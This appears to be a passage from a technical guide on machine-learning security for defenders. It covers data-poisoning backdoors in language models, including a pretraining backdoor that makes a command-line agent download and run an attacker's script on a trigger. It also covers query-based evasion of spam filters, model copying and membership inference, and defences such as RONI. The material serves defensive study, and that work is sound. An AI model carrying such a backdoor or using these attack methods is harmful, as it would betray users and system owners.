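They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in the training data. Half of the models, including all of those with 7 or 13 billion parameters, trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The other half were all models of the two smaller sizes, and they trained on half or double that amount. At 20 tokens per parameter, the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input.

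To measure success, the team compared the perplexity of the model's text with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and it is very high for gibberish. An increase of 50 meant noticeable damage. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 in models of every size, while 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. This more than 20-fold difference in share had little effect on the result.

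This seems to contradict the SpamBayes result, but messages A and B suggest how both can be true. Clean text almost never contains the trigger, so adding more of it gives the model no evidence against the planted rule, whereas a larger inbox contains more honest uses of the words that a dictionary attack tries to corrupt. Souly and colleagues offer another possible explanation, that larger models learn from fewer examples, which makes up for the dilution. Their experiments do not separate the two explanations.

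Fine-tuning gave similar results. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests except when they contained a trigger. They used data sets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples and fitted a formula for the attack's success rate, where *n* is the size of the data set and *b* the number of poisoned examples:

$$\text{success} = 0.86 \cdot n^{-0.86^{\,b}}$$

With 30 poisoned examples, the formula gives a success rate of 80% for 1,000 examples and 76% for 100,000, so a hundred times as much data makes almost no difference. A program picked this formula out of many candidates, and Souly and colleagues warn that small changes to the data can lead to a different one. The formula is therefore safer for describing the general pattern than for predicting a particular attack.

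The number of poisoned examples needed is also constant only for a given way of training. When the team fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger, they needed 20 poisoned examples at the highest learning rate and 90 at the lowest to succeed more than 80% of the time. (The learning rate sets how much each example changes the weights.) The order of the examples also mattered. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of fine-tuning, enough clean data afterwards removed the Llama backdoor almost completely.

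The figure of 250 comes from tests of one simple backdoor, which causes an availability violation, in models of up to 13 billion parameters. The team did not test whether more complex behaviour takes more documents, or whether a backdoor planted in pre-training survives realistic fine-tuning and safety training. In a small simulation with the language-switching backdoor, they trained poisoned models to answer German questions in English. A thousand such examples or fewer cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%, and 2,000 brought it close to zero in Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. But this training directly targeted the planted behaviour, and a real developer would not know which behaviour to train away.

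### Can an attacker plant 250 documents?

A few poisoned documents are alarming only if they reach the training data. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely this is when an attacker posts comments on other people's websites. They sampled 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use, and followed simulated comments through the usual steps of preparing training data.

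| Step | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment is still there after software extracts the text | 71.9% |
| The page passes the filters for form, language and quality | 5.5% |
| All three | 0.13% |

At this rate, an attacker must try about 190,000 pages to get 250 into the final data. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million, which they consider feasible for automated commenting software. Advertisements did not work because the text that the crawler extracts does not include their content.

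An attacker can skip pages without comments, so using only the last two steps, 250 pages would take about 6,300 successful posts. The real effort might be much higher, because the 3.4% of pages with a comment system includes some that require an account, and because site owners delete spam. The researchers simulated the posts to avoid harming real sites, so they did not measure how many would stay up.

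A poisoned comment also may not be equivalent to one of the 250 documents in the other study. The simulated comments averaged 37.5 words, while the poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. A page with one poisoned comment contains far less of the attacker's text, and nobody has shown that 250 such pages are enough. The damage also depends on the form of the poison, because some developers use a language model to rewrite web text before training on it. In experiments by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed gibberish poison but preserved about two-thirds of false or slanted claims written in ordinary prose.

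### What is left after the rest of training

Later stages of training can weaken or reveal the effect of poisoned data, so damage measured straight after pre-training may be too high or too low. Graf and colleagues trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data containing planted comments that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. The bias was clear after pre-training, but once the models were fine-tuned on clean instructions, the smallest kept about 40% of the effect and one with 709 million parameters kept less than 15%.

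*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) reported a much more dangerous backdoor that did survive. The team trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a script from the attacker's server, so the attacker could change the script at any time without touching the model again.

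The most successful poison consisted of ordinary-looking technical documents, such as change logs, that stated the planted rule as a fact. These documents usually worked better than sample conversations in which an assistant carried out the command. The team compared two triggers. One was a string of rare characters that the attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on computers at the AI company Anthropic. The table gives the share of test requests for which the fully trained model produced the malicious command in at least one of 32 attempts.

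| Model size | File-path trigger | Rare-character trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Counting the best of 32 attempts makes sense when an attacker needs to succeed only once, but it overstates the backdoor's reliability. A result of 92.7% is compatible with an average success rate of about 8% per attempt. Even that rate would be a serious flaw in an agent that handles thousands of requests. The poisoned models never produced the command on ordinary command-line requests without the trigger, and they scored about as well as clean models on general tests. Routine evaluation would therefore not have revealed the backdoor.

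In these experiments the attack became stronger with model size, but the bias in the study by Graf and colleagues faded faster in larger models. The results do not directly contradict each other, because Graf and colleagues measured a general preference between companies, while these experiments measured a specific action tied to a trigger that clean training data would almost never contain. A plausible explanation is that further training has more chances to change a preference that shows up in many answers, but neither team tested this, and both used small models.

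The agent study also doesn't settle whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data. Its main result used 100 million tokens of poison, over 200 times the 420,000 tokens in the earlier study's 250 documents. The 4-billion-parameter model still produced the command in some tests when poison made up only 0.0005% of the data, or about 500,000 tokens. That is close to the earlier study's amount, but occasional success is a much weaker result than a reliable backdoor. Hu and colleagues trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens, so halving the share always halved the number. To separate the two effects, they would have had to vary the amount of clean data as well.

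### When the attacker wants to make the whole model worse

Someone who wants to damage a model's answers on ordinary input, without a trigger, has to compete with all the clean data. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied this case by corrupting a controlled share ε of the training text and measuring the relative increase Δ in perplexity on clean text. The results followed an approximate power law:

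$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

The exponent *a* determines how much a defender gains by cleaning the data. A simple argument suggests that it should be 2. If a small amount of poison shifts the model's parameters from their best values by a distance proportional to ε, the loss rises with the square of that distance, and so with ε². Removing half of the poison would then remove three-quarters of the damage.

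The measured exponents were not whole numbers, and they changed with model size and over the course of training. To explain how this can happen, the team analysed a simplified regression problem in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful information. The learner limits the influence of these examples. A stricter limit keeps out more poison but also discards more useful information, and the best compromise depends on ε. If *q* describes how quickly extreme examples become rarer, the exponent is *q*/(*q* + 2) when the amount of data stays in proportion to the number of parameters, and 2 − 2/*q* when data are plentiful. For *q* = 3, these are 0.6 and about 1.33. Removing 90% of the poison would cut the damage to about a quarter in the first case and to about a twentieth in the second.

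Halder and colleagues acknowledge that the link from this regression problem to real language models is a hypothesis. Still, their measurements are a good reason not to extrapolate linearly from heavy contamination to light. With an exponent below 1, a defender who extrapolated that way from a test at 10% contamination would underestimate the damage at 0.1%.

### Running a contamination test

A defender can test whether the number of poisoned examples or their share of the data matters for its system by changing the amount of clean data. Suppose a company fine-tunes an assistant on 20,000 customer conversations and worries that some customers might plant a backdoor. It can add 50 examples of a harmless backdoor, such as a rule to answer in German after an odd phrase, to a copy of the data and measure how often the rule works. It then repeats the test with 50 examples in 40,000 conversations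 and with 100 in 40,000. If 50 examples work as often in the larger dataset as in the original, the number matters. If only the test with 100 matches the original result, the share matters, and collecting more clean data will help.

The test should include every later stage of training, since each can change the damage. It also helps to run each setting several times with different random orderings of the data, especially near the point where the attack begins to work. Souly and colleagues ran extra trials on GPT-3.5-turbo with 30 to 60 poisoned examples because the results varied in that range. The company should then compare the number of examples that caused damage with the number one customer could submit. If 50 are enough and a single account can contribute 200 conversations a month, the current limit on accounts would not prevent the attack.

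## Estimate what an attacker gains by probing

An attacker who cannot influence training can still study the finished model by sending it chosen inputs, called probes or queries. The defender estimates how many queries a useful attack takes and compares that number with the attacker's *query budget*, the number the attacker can send before running out of money, time or accounts. Some attacks need no queries, so the defender also has to estimate how much probing improves an attack.

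### What each answer gives away

An attacker who gets no answers has to rely on prior knowledge or on a substitute model trained on similar data. An attack that fools the substitute may *transfer*, meaning it also fools the real model, because models trained on similar data tend to learn similar rules.

The word lists that Lowd and Meek built without queries were close to a substitute model, because they ranked words by how common they are in English compared with spam, which is nearly how a Graham-like filter calculates its weights. Using news articles as the sample of English, they estimated that adding 112 words would get half of the blocked spam past the Graham-like filter, but that the logistic regression filter would require 735. With Usenet posts, the estimates were 257 words for the Graham-like filter and 149 for logistic regression. So an attack can transfer well to one learner and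 badly to another trained on the same mail. A spammer who didn't know which of the two filters was in use would do better with the Usenet list, because it would need at most 257 words, compared with 735 for the news list.

An attacker who can see the model's labels doesn't have to rely on transfer. A spammer can open an account with the email service, send test messages to it and check which ones reach the inbox. The attacker can also use the labels to build a better substitute model. The PDF experiment did this using the detector's labels for only 100 files.

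Scores reveal much more than labels. In the earlier example of a filter that adds up word weights, inserting "meeting" lowered a spam message's score from 1.5 to 0.4, still above the threshold of zero. An attacker who sees only labels learns that the message is still blocked, while one who sees scores learns that "meeting" weighs exactly −1.1. By querying the original message once, then once with each of 1,000 other words inserted separately, the attacker learns all 1,000 weights in 1,001 queries. If the filter uses logistic regression, reporting a probability *p* instead of the sum does not hide the weights, because ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) recovers the sum.

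### Testing a thousand words with labels alone

Labels are enough to find useful words once the attacker has a message close to the boundary. Suppose the filter blocks one message and accepts another, and the two differ in 64 words. The attacker puts the 64 differences in some order and makes the first 32 changes to the blocked message. If the filter still blocks it, the answer must change somewhere in the remaining 32 steps. If the filter accepts it, the answer must have changed in the first 32. Each query halves the range, so after 6 queries the attacker has two messages that differ in a single word and get opposite answers. This works on any filter that always gives the same answer to the same message. (Lowd and Meek's own procedure changes one word at a time, which could take 64 queries.)

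The attacker then adds each of 1,000 candidate words, one at a time, to the message that the filter barely blocks. Any word that gets the message accepted is a good word. The whole attack takes 1,006 queries.

Suppose the just-blocked message scores 0.3 and its accepted neighbour −0.5. Adding a word that weighs −0.4 lowers the blocked message's score to −0.1, so the message is accepted and the attacker identifies the word as useful. A word that weighs −0.2 leaves the score at 0.1, and the attacker cannot tell it from a useless or harmful word, although two such words together would have been enough. The test also can't distinguish a weight of −0.4 from one of −1.1, because it shows only that a word counts towards legitimacy by more than the message's distance from the boundary, which the attacker doesn't know. If that distance is large, few words will get the message accepted, and the attacker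 has to start again from another pair.

Lowd and Meek showed how to compare the sizes of weights without seeing a score. The attacker adds a known spammy word to the just-blocked message and tries the good words again. If the spammy word weighs 0.5, the message scores 0.8. The good word that weighs −1.1 still gets the message through, but the one that weighs −0.4 no longer does. By repeating this with different spammy words, the attacker can identify the good words with the strongest effect.

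They ran both versions 100 times against each filter, with a dictionary of 23,000 words. The table shows how many words they had to add to get half of the blocked spam through, and how many queries they needed on average to find those words.

| Attack | Graham-like filter | Logistic regression filter |
|---|---|---|
| Best list without queries | 112 words, 0 queries | 149 words, 0 queries |
| First good words found | 59 words, 3,083 queries | 20 words, 4,262 queries |
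| Heaviest good words | 29 words, 61,982 queries | 9 words, 68,987 queries |

The logistic regression filter looks safer than the Graham-like filter if attackers can't query it, but it is far easier to fool if they can. It relies more heavily on a few features. Its strongest sign of legitimacy carried 63% of the weight needed to get a typical blocked spam through, compared with 13% in the Graham-like filter. An attacker will probably miss those few features by guessing but will find many of them by probing. A defender who compares filters against only one kind of attacker may therefore pick the wrong filter.

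### The cheapest input that gets through

A list of good words gets spam delivered, but it doesn't tell the spammer whether a smaller change would have worked. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, made this a formal problem. The attacker has an ideal input *x^a*, such as the sales pitch in its most persuasive form, and every departure from it has a cost:

$$a(x) = \sum_i a_i\,|x_i - x_i^a|$$

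The weight *a_i* measures how much changing feature *i* hurts the attacker, so removing the product's name might have a higher weight than removing "the". The attacker wants the input with the smallest total weighted change that the model accepts, or one whose total is within a fixed factor of the smallest. Lowd and Meek count a type of model as easy to attack if the number of queries needed to find such an input grows only polynomially, that is, no faster than some fixed power of the number of features, the length of the model's description and the size of the attacker's starting examples.

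They assume that the attacker knows the features, can send any combination of them and already has one blocked and one accepted message. Even then, some filters are safe from this attack, such as one that accepts exactly two messages. If the attacker has the one that is less useful to them, no query gives a hint about the better one, and with 30 yes-or-no features there are about a billion combinations to try. Nobody would use such a filter, because it would block almost all legitimate mail.

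Linear models are easy to attack. When the features are continuous, an attacker can get as close to the minimum cost as desired by changing only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost. Suppose an input scores 6 above the threshold. One feature has a weight of 2 and costs 1 per unit to change, and another has a weight of 3 and costs 2 per unit. To bring the score down to the threshold, the attacker can move the first feature by 3 units at a cost of 3, or the second by 2 units at a cost of 4. The attacker has to learn the weights first, which takes one search along each feature.

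Yes-or-no features, such as the presence of a word, make the problem harder. Lowd and Meek proved that deciding whether a given word can ever change a linear filter's answer is NP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient method that always works. But the attacker does not need to know this about every word. If every change costs the same, a simple procedure finds a disguise with at most twice the minimum number of changes:

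1. Start from an accepted message and list its differences from the ideal spam.
2. Undo any difference that the filter does not need in order to accept the message.
3. Try to replace two of the remaining differences with a single new one.
4. Repeat until neither step helps.

If a disguise with fewer than half as many changes existed, at least one of its changes would do more than the two weakest changes in the current message combined. The third step would then have found a replacement, so the procedure could not have stopped.

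Lowd and Meek tested a faster version of this procedure on the same two spam filters, with 1,000 runs for each filter and word list. With the 23,000-word dictionary, the median disguise took 23 changes and 261,000 queries against the Graham-like filter, and 10 changes and 119,000 queries against logistic regression. Using only the 1,000 most common English words cut the queries to about 25,000 for the Graham-like filter and 10,000 for logistic regression, but raised the changes to 34 and 12. More than half of the disguises were within 17% of the minimum number of changes, and none needed more than 1.5 times the minimum, well inside the guarantee.

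These figures exclude runs in which the attacker could not find a first pair of messages on opposite sides of the boundary. This happened in 16% of the runs against the Graham-like filter and 28% of those against logistic regression, because the experiment allowed swaps only in the body of the email. Lowd and Meek expected that a real spammer would get around this by changing the subject line or starting from different messages.

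### Evasion without a map of the boundary

For continuous features, Lowd and Meek's attacker first learns the model's weights and then calculates the evasion. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010) showed in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* that the attacker can skip the first step, and that the attack also works on many models with curved boundaries. Their result covers models in which either the blocked inputs or the accepted inputs form a *convex* set, meaning that the straight line between any two members stays inside the set. Both sets are convex in a linear model, and the accepted set is convex in the sphere-shaped outlier detector described earlier.

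The simpler case is a convex blocked set, meaning that if the model blocks two points, it also blocks every point on the straight line between them. Suppose that each unit of change costs 1 and the attacker considers changing one feature by 2 and another by 1, for a total cost of 3. This point lies on the line between changing only the first feature by 3 and changing only the second by 3, so if the model blocks both of those, it blocks this one too. The same holds for any number of features, so the attacker can find out whether any evasion costs *C* or less by changing each feature alone by *C*, once up and once down. This takes 2*D* queries for *D* features. If the model blocks them all, the minimum cost is above *C*. If it accepts one, the attacker has an evasion at cost *C* and can look for a lower-cost one.

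The attacker narrows down *C* by repeated halving, on a logarithmic scale. If the minimum lies between *C*⁺ and *C*⁻ at the start, getting within a factor of 1 + *ε* of it takes

$$L = \left\lceil \log_2 \frac{\log_2 (C^-/C^+)}{\log_2 (1+\varepsilon)} \right\rceil$$

rounds and at most 2*DL* queries. Say there are 100 features, the minimum cost is somewhere between 1 and 1,024, and the attacker wants to be within 10% of it. Then *L* is 7, and 1,400 queries are enough. Getting within 1% takes at most 2,000.

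A refined method needs on the order of *L* + √*L*·*D* queries, which is better for large *L*, but in practice *L* is small because it grows so slowly. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) gives an explicit bound in its proof. Under that bound, the refined method may take 1,407 queries in the 10% case, so it guarantees no saving there, and 1,610 in the 1% case. Nelson and colleagues also proved that in the worst case no method can use fewer queries than the larger of *D* and *L*, which is 100 here. A defender cannot treat 100 as a safe limit, because this bound applies to the hardest models of this type and to an attacker who knows nothing else about the model.

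When the accepted set is the convex one, the evasion that requires the least change may alter several features at once, so testing features one at a time can miss it. The attacker can instead take a random walk through the accepted set and repeatedly cut away the part that would require too much change. This takes on the order of *D*⁵ queries, ignoring logarithmic factors, or 10 billion for 100 features. An attacker who knows that the accepted set is a sphere needs far fewer. A sphere in 100 dimensions is defined by 100 centre coordinates and a radius, so 101 suitable points on the boundary determine it. At ten queries per point, that takes about 1,000 queries.

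The results also depend on how the attacker measures the change to an input. Adding up the separate changes suits spam, where each altered word makes the pitch a little worse. If the attacker instead measures straight-line distance, and the blocked set is convex, finding an evasion with nearly the smallest possible change can take a number of queries that grows exponentially with *D*. This protection is limited, because the one-feature search still finds an evasion at most about √*D* times the minimum distance, or about ten times for 100 features. Whether the attacker can accept a change that large depends on the attack.

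Nelson and colleagues assume that the model does not change during the attack and that the attacker can query any point, which a real spammer cannot do. They also ignore secrecy. Their queries start from the input that the attacker wants accepted, so a defender who examines the queries can more easily guess the plan.

### Copying the model

An evader needs only one accepted input and can leave most of the boundary unexplored. *Model extraction* is harder because the copy must match the original's outputs wherever the copier wants to use it. Fully reconstructing a general convex boundary can take exponentially many queries, even though evasion takes far fewer.

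Linear models are again the easiest to copy. If the attacker sees scores, *D* + 1 queries reveal all the weights and the constant of a model with *D* features. If the attacker sees only labels, they can use Lowd and Meek's method for continuous features, which starts at a point on the decision boundary, moves one feature by a known amount to leave the boundary, and measures how far each of the other features has to move to get back. If the first feature moved by 1 and another brings the input back after moving by 0.5, the second has twice the weight. The method gives only relative weights, but these are enough to copy the model's decisions, because multiplying all the weights and the threshold by the same positive number doesn't change them. At ten queries per feature, copying a model with 100 features takes about 1,000 queries.

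For more complicated models, the copier collects the original's answers to many inputs and trains a new model on them. A copier gets much more per query from a language model than from a filter, because a filter's label is a single bit, while a 500-token answer provides 500 examples of which token comes next. Someone who wants only one skill, such as drafting contracts, can limit the queries to that skill, so a defender should count the queries needed to make a useful copy of that skill rather than of the whole model.

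To test how easily an attacker could copy a model, the defender can train a copy using a fixed number of queries and then compare the two models on fresh inputs. If they agree on all of 300 random inputs, the defender can be about 95% confident that they disagree on less than 1% of such inputs. This disagreement rate is an average over ordinary inputs, so it shows whether the copy could replace the product. To find out whether the copy would help an attacker evade the original, the defender has to design attacks on the copy and count how many also work on the original.

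### Finding out who was in the training data

Membership inference tests whether a particular record, such as one patient's file, was in the training data. It works to the extent that a model fits its training examples better than other examples of the same kind. In the simplest version, the attacker submits the record, calculates the loss from the model's score and guesses "member" if the loss is low. With a language model, the attacker checks how high a probability the model assigns to a document's text.

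Some records are easy for any model, so a low loss alone proves little. A more careful attacker trains several substitute models with the record and several without it, and notes what scores each group gives. If the real model returns the score *s*, the strength of the evidence is

$$\Lambda = \frac{p(s \mid \text{record in training})}{p(s \mid \text{record not in training})}$$

Suppose Λ is 3. If the attacker thought membership was as likely as not, the probability rises from 50% to 75%. If only one candidate in a hundred was in the training data, it rises from 1% to about 3%, which is still too low to conclude that the candidate was a member.

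The false-positive rate matters most when an attacker sifts through many records. Suppose 100 of 10,000 candidates were in the training data and a membership test detects 10% of them. With a false-positive rate of 1%, it flags 10 members and 99 others. At 0.1%, it flags 10 members and about 10 others, so about half of the flagged records are members. A defender should report how many members the test finds at a very low false-positive rate, because a test with good average accuracy can still be unable to identify anyone reliably, while one with poor average accuracy may identify a few people with near certainty.

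The defender also has to draw members and non-members from the same source and period. If all the members are articles from before 2025 and all the non-members are newer, a test could score well just by separating articles by date.

If the model returns only labels, the attacker can alter the record step by step until the label changes, on the theory that training examples tend to lie further from the decision boundary. This takes many more queries per record. If the model returns scores, one query to it may be enough, since the attacker can do the rest offline using the substitute models.

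### From a number of queries to an exposure

Suppose an attack takes *Q* queries, each account may send *r* queries a day, and the attacker has *n* accounts. If the accounts work in parallel, the attack takes

$$t = \frac{Q}{n\,r}$$

days. The defender can turn this around and ask how many accounts the attacker needs to finish before the model changes. The table assumes a limit of 100 queries per account per day and a filter that retrains every week, so one account provides 700 queries.

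| Attack | Queries | Days with one account | Accounts needed to finish in a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership of one record, using a score | 1 | Less than 1 | 1 |
| Testing 1,000 words (worked example) | 1,006 | 11 | 2 |
| Evasion within 10% of minimum cost, 100 features | 1,400 | 14 | 2 |
| First good words, logistic regression filter | 4,262 | 43 | 7 |
| Heaviest good words, logistic regression filter | 68,987 | 690 | 99 |
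| Cheapest disguise from the full dictionary, same filter | 119,000 | 1,190 | 170 |

If accounts are free, an attacker can afford any of these attacks. If each account requires a verified phone number, the last two become expensive, while the others remain cheap. A query limit barely protects the person whose record is in the first row.

An attacker can easily divide the work among accounts when the queries do not depend on each other. In the worked example, the attacker has to send the first six queries in order but can send the other thousand all at once. In searches where each query depends on the previous answer, the delay before each answer matters as well as the daily limit.

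The published query counts probably make a system look safer than it is. The 4,262 is an average, and Lowd and Meek report that over 60% of their searches for the first good words found 100 of them in under 1,000 queries, for which two accounts would be enough instead of seven. They also designed their algorithm for finding the best disguise to be easy to analyse rather than to save queries, and expected that an attacker who knew the field could use far fewer. A defender should therefore plan for the luckier attackers and leave a wide margin.

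The result also has to be worth the effort of probing to the attacker. Lowd and Meek thought 100,000 queries reasonable for a spammer who wanted to get 10 million emails past a filter, which is one query per hundred emails. For a filter that guards only 1,000 accounts, even 10,000 queries might be too many. A small organisation therefore gets some protection from having its own filter, but loses it if it uses the same filter as millions of others, because a spammer can then use what the queries reveal against all of them.

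Finally, the defender should compare each result with what the attacker could do without any queries. Against the logistic regression filter, a spammer who couldn't probe would have to add 149 words instead of 20, or instead of 9 if the spammer could have run the longer search. If a message with 149 extra words sells just as well, stopping the probing gains the defender little. If the extra text puts readers off, or the service rejects messages padded to that length, the spammer depends on probing, and the number of accounts one person can open becomes an important security setting.

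## Protect the training process

Once a defender knows how much contamination a system can take, they can prevent serious damage by limiting who can contribute training data, removing harmful examples before training, or using a learner that tolerates them. In 2011 Huang and colleagues thought removal might often be the only realistic choice. Later experiments have given less reason to rely on removal, and in practice a defender will probably need to combine all three.

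### Limit what one contributor can add

A large advantage of limiting contributions is that the defender doesn't have to know what a harmful example looks like. Suppose 50 planted conversations are enough to put a backdoor in a customer assistant. If the company trains on at most 10 conversations per account, an attacker needs five accounts instead of one. How much this helps depends on how hard accounts are to get. A per-sender limit wouldn't protect an email filter, because anyone can forge a sender's address. The filter's owner could refuse to train on mail from strangers, but then the filter wouldn't learn about most new spam, because it comes from strangers.

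Checking labels by hand stops a spammer who needs spam labelled as legitimate, but not the dictionary attack or the red herring attack, which work with correct labels.

A defender can also dilute the attacker's data by keeping all old data. With ten times as much clean data, an attacker needs ten times as many points to attack the outlier detector described earlier. But as Huang and colleagues point out, the model then adapts less and less to legitimate changes.

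### Testing each message before training on it

In 2010 Barreno and colleagues proposed a way to remove harmful examples that they called Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI. It measures what each candidate message does to the filter. In their experiments on SpamBayes, they started from an inbox of about 1,000 labelled messages and proceeded as follows:

1. Set aside 25 spam and 25 legitimate messages for calibration.
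2. From the other 950, draw three pairs of sets, each with 100 messages for training and 100 for a quiz.
3. For each pair, train one filter on the training set and a second on the same set plus the candidate.
4. Run both filters on the quiz messages, and average the change in correctly classified spam and in correctly classified legitimate mail over the three pairs.
5. Do the same with every calibration message to find out how much an ordinary message changes these results.
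6. Reject the candidate if either of its changes is more than three standard deviations below the calibration median.

Suppose the calibration messages change the share of legitimate mail classified correctly by a median of zero, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. The limit is then a loss of 1.5 points. RONI would keep a candidate that costs one point and reject one that costs four. (These numbers are invented.)

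The training sets are small because a single candidate's effect would be much harder to see in larger ones. One candidate among 101 messages is about 1% of the data, the level of contamination at which the dictionary attack ruined the full filter. Among 1,000 messages, it would be only 0.1%.

RONI rejected every message from all three versions of the dictionary attack. Each message shifted the error rates by more than five standard deviations. The filter went back to accepting 95% of legitimate mail, compared with 4.6% under the optimal attack.

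The defence also has a drawback when nobody is attacking. It excluded 2.8% of ordinary legitimate messages and 3.1% of ordinary spam from training, and the share of legitimate mail that the filter classified correctly fell from 97% to 95%. (The 97% figure is from the table of results; one sentence in the paper gives it as 98%.) The share of spam it caught rose from 80% to 87%, perhaps because training on some ordinary emails makes the filter less accurate.

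Whether RONI is worth using depends on the threat. The mail service in the earlier cost example receives 10,000 legitimate messages a day and loses 100 for each one it blocks. On clean data, RONI raised the share of legitimate mail marked as spam from 0.0% to 0.3%, which would cost the service about 3,000 a day. The attack with an ordinary English dictionary would block 12% of legitimate mail, which would cost 120,000 a day. If we ignore the mail marked "unsure" and the extra spam caught, RONI lowers the service's expected cost when the attack would otherwise be in effect on more than one day in 40.

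Training also took about a hundred times as long, because the program trained several filters for every candidate. Barreno and colleagues had not optimised the program, and the work is easy to divide among machines. A harder problem is that RONI may slow learning even when there is no attack. When a new kind of spam looks much like legitimate mail, the first examples that users label may do more harm than good on the quiz, and RONI would reject the messages that the filter needs. Barreno and colleagues could not say how often this would happen.

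### Why RONI misses focused attacks

RONI did badly against the focused attack, in which the attacker tries to block one expected email. It rejected 7% of the attack messages when the attacker guessed 10% of the target's words, and 25% when the attacker guessed all of them. The table shows the results for the target emails at 1% contamination.

| Share of words guessed | Accepted, without RONI | Accepted, with RONI | Marked as spam, without RONI | Marked as spam, with RONI |
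|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 79% | 0.0% | 2.7% |
| 30% | 30% | 36% | 5.2% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 19% | 23% | 20% |
| 90% | 0.0% | 20% | 79% | 62% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 21% | 86% | 66% |

Going from none to 21% is an improvement, but an attacker who can block four out of five targets will not mind much.

This is probably because few words of the expected email occur in the quiz messages, so the quiz results barely change. An attacker who guesses more of that email's words creates more overlap with other mail, so RONI catches more of these attacks. RONI should have the same weakness against backdoors, since no quiz message contains the trigger.

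A company that knows what it has to protect could add its own past bids or orders to the quiz and score them separately. This might work for targets the company can foresee, though the experiments didn't try it. RONI would still test candidates one at a time, so it can miss messages that are harmful mainly in combination.

### Poison that passes the filters

Most data filters need less computation than RONI because they look for training examples that seem out of place instead of measuring harm. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) points out that these filters assume poisoned examples lie far from clean ones.

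Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested what happens when the attacker knows about the filter. They considered five filters, each of which scores every example and discards the strangest, for instance the top 5% of each class. The scores were:

- the distance from the centre of the example's class
- that distance measured only along the line between the two class centres
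- the example's loss under a model trained on all the data
- how far the example lies outside the few directions that account for most of the variation in the data
- the distance to its fifth-nearest neighbour

The older attacks tested in the paper all failed against these filters, but the paper's new attacks got through. With 3% poisoned data, they raised the error of a linear spam classifier on the Enron emails from 3% to 24%, and the error of a film-review classifier from 12% to 29%.

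The nearest-neighbour filter is the easiest to evade. If an attacker submits six copies of a hostile example, each copy has five neighbours at distance zero, so none looks isolated. Removing exact duplicates would not help much, since the attacker can make the copies slightly different.

A filter based on distance from the class centre is harder, because a few examples hardly move the centre. Here the attacker treats the filter's limit as one more constraint:

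$$\max_{D_p} \; L(\hat\theta; D_{\text{test}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |D_p| = \varepsilon\,|D_c| \;\text{ and }\; s(x,y) < \tau_y \text{ for every } (x,y) \in D_p$$

*D_c* is the clean data, *D_p* the poison, and ε its size relative to the clean data. *L* is the test error of the defender's final model θ̂, *s* is the filter's score, and τ is the limit on that score. The exact problem is intractable, so Koh and colleagues used shortcuts. One is to choose a bad model with low training error but high test error, then look for examples that would lead the learner to it. Because these examples fit the bad model well, a filter that looks for high loss is unlikely to reject them. For the linear classifiers in the study, copies of two distinct examples can do as much damage as a more varied set.

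They also found that a stronger penalty on complexity can make a learner more vulnerable. This complicates the advice from 2006 that a learner with strong prior assumptions is harder to manipulate. The reason is presumably that a less flexible model can't fit a few strange examples without also changing its other answers.

The attacker in these experiments had many advantages, including knowledge of the clean training data, the training procedure and even the test data. The learners were linear, and a person might have noticed that the poisoned examples looked odd. But the results show that passing a statistical filter is weak evidence that data are clean. Such a filter is still worth running because it takes little effort and stopped every attacker who had not planned for it.

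### What one hostile number can do

A learning algorithm that tolerates bad data does not need to detect it. This idea comes from robust statistics, which studies procedures whose results can change only a little when a small share of the data is arbitrary.

The mean and median of 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 are both 12. If an attacker replaces the 14 with 1,000, the mean jumps to 209.2 but the median stays at 12. If the attacker uses −1,000 instead, the median falls to 11. An attacker who can replace the 14 with any number can move the mean anywhere, but the median will stay between 11 and 12.

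The *breakdown point* is the share of the data that an attacker must control to move the result as far as they want. One number out of five is enough to move the mean, but moving the median takes three. In large samples, the breakdown point is close to zero for the mean and 50% for the median.

The *influence function* measures the effect of a very small contamination. Let *F* be the distribution of honest data, *H*(*F*) the result of the procedure, and Δ_z a distribution with all its weight on one value *z*. Then

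$$IF(z) = \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \frac{H\big((1-\varepsilon)F + \varepsilon\Delta_z\big) - H(F)}{\varepsilon}$$

If *H* is the mean and the honest mean is *m*, the contaminated mean is (1 − ε)*m* + ε*z*. Subtracting *m* and dividing by ε leaves *z* − *m*, which grows without limit as *z* moves away from *m*. The influence on the median levels off, because once *z* lies above the middle of the data, moving it further up doesn't change the median. Nelson writes that a defender would like a procedure with a high breakdown point and a bounded influence function.

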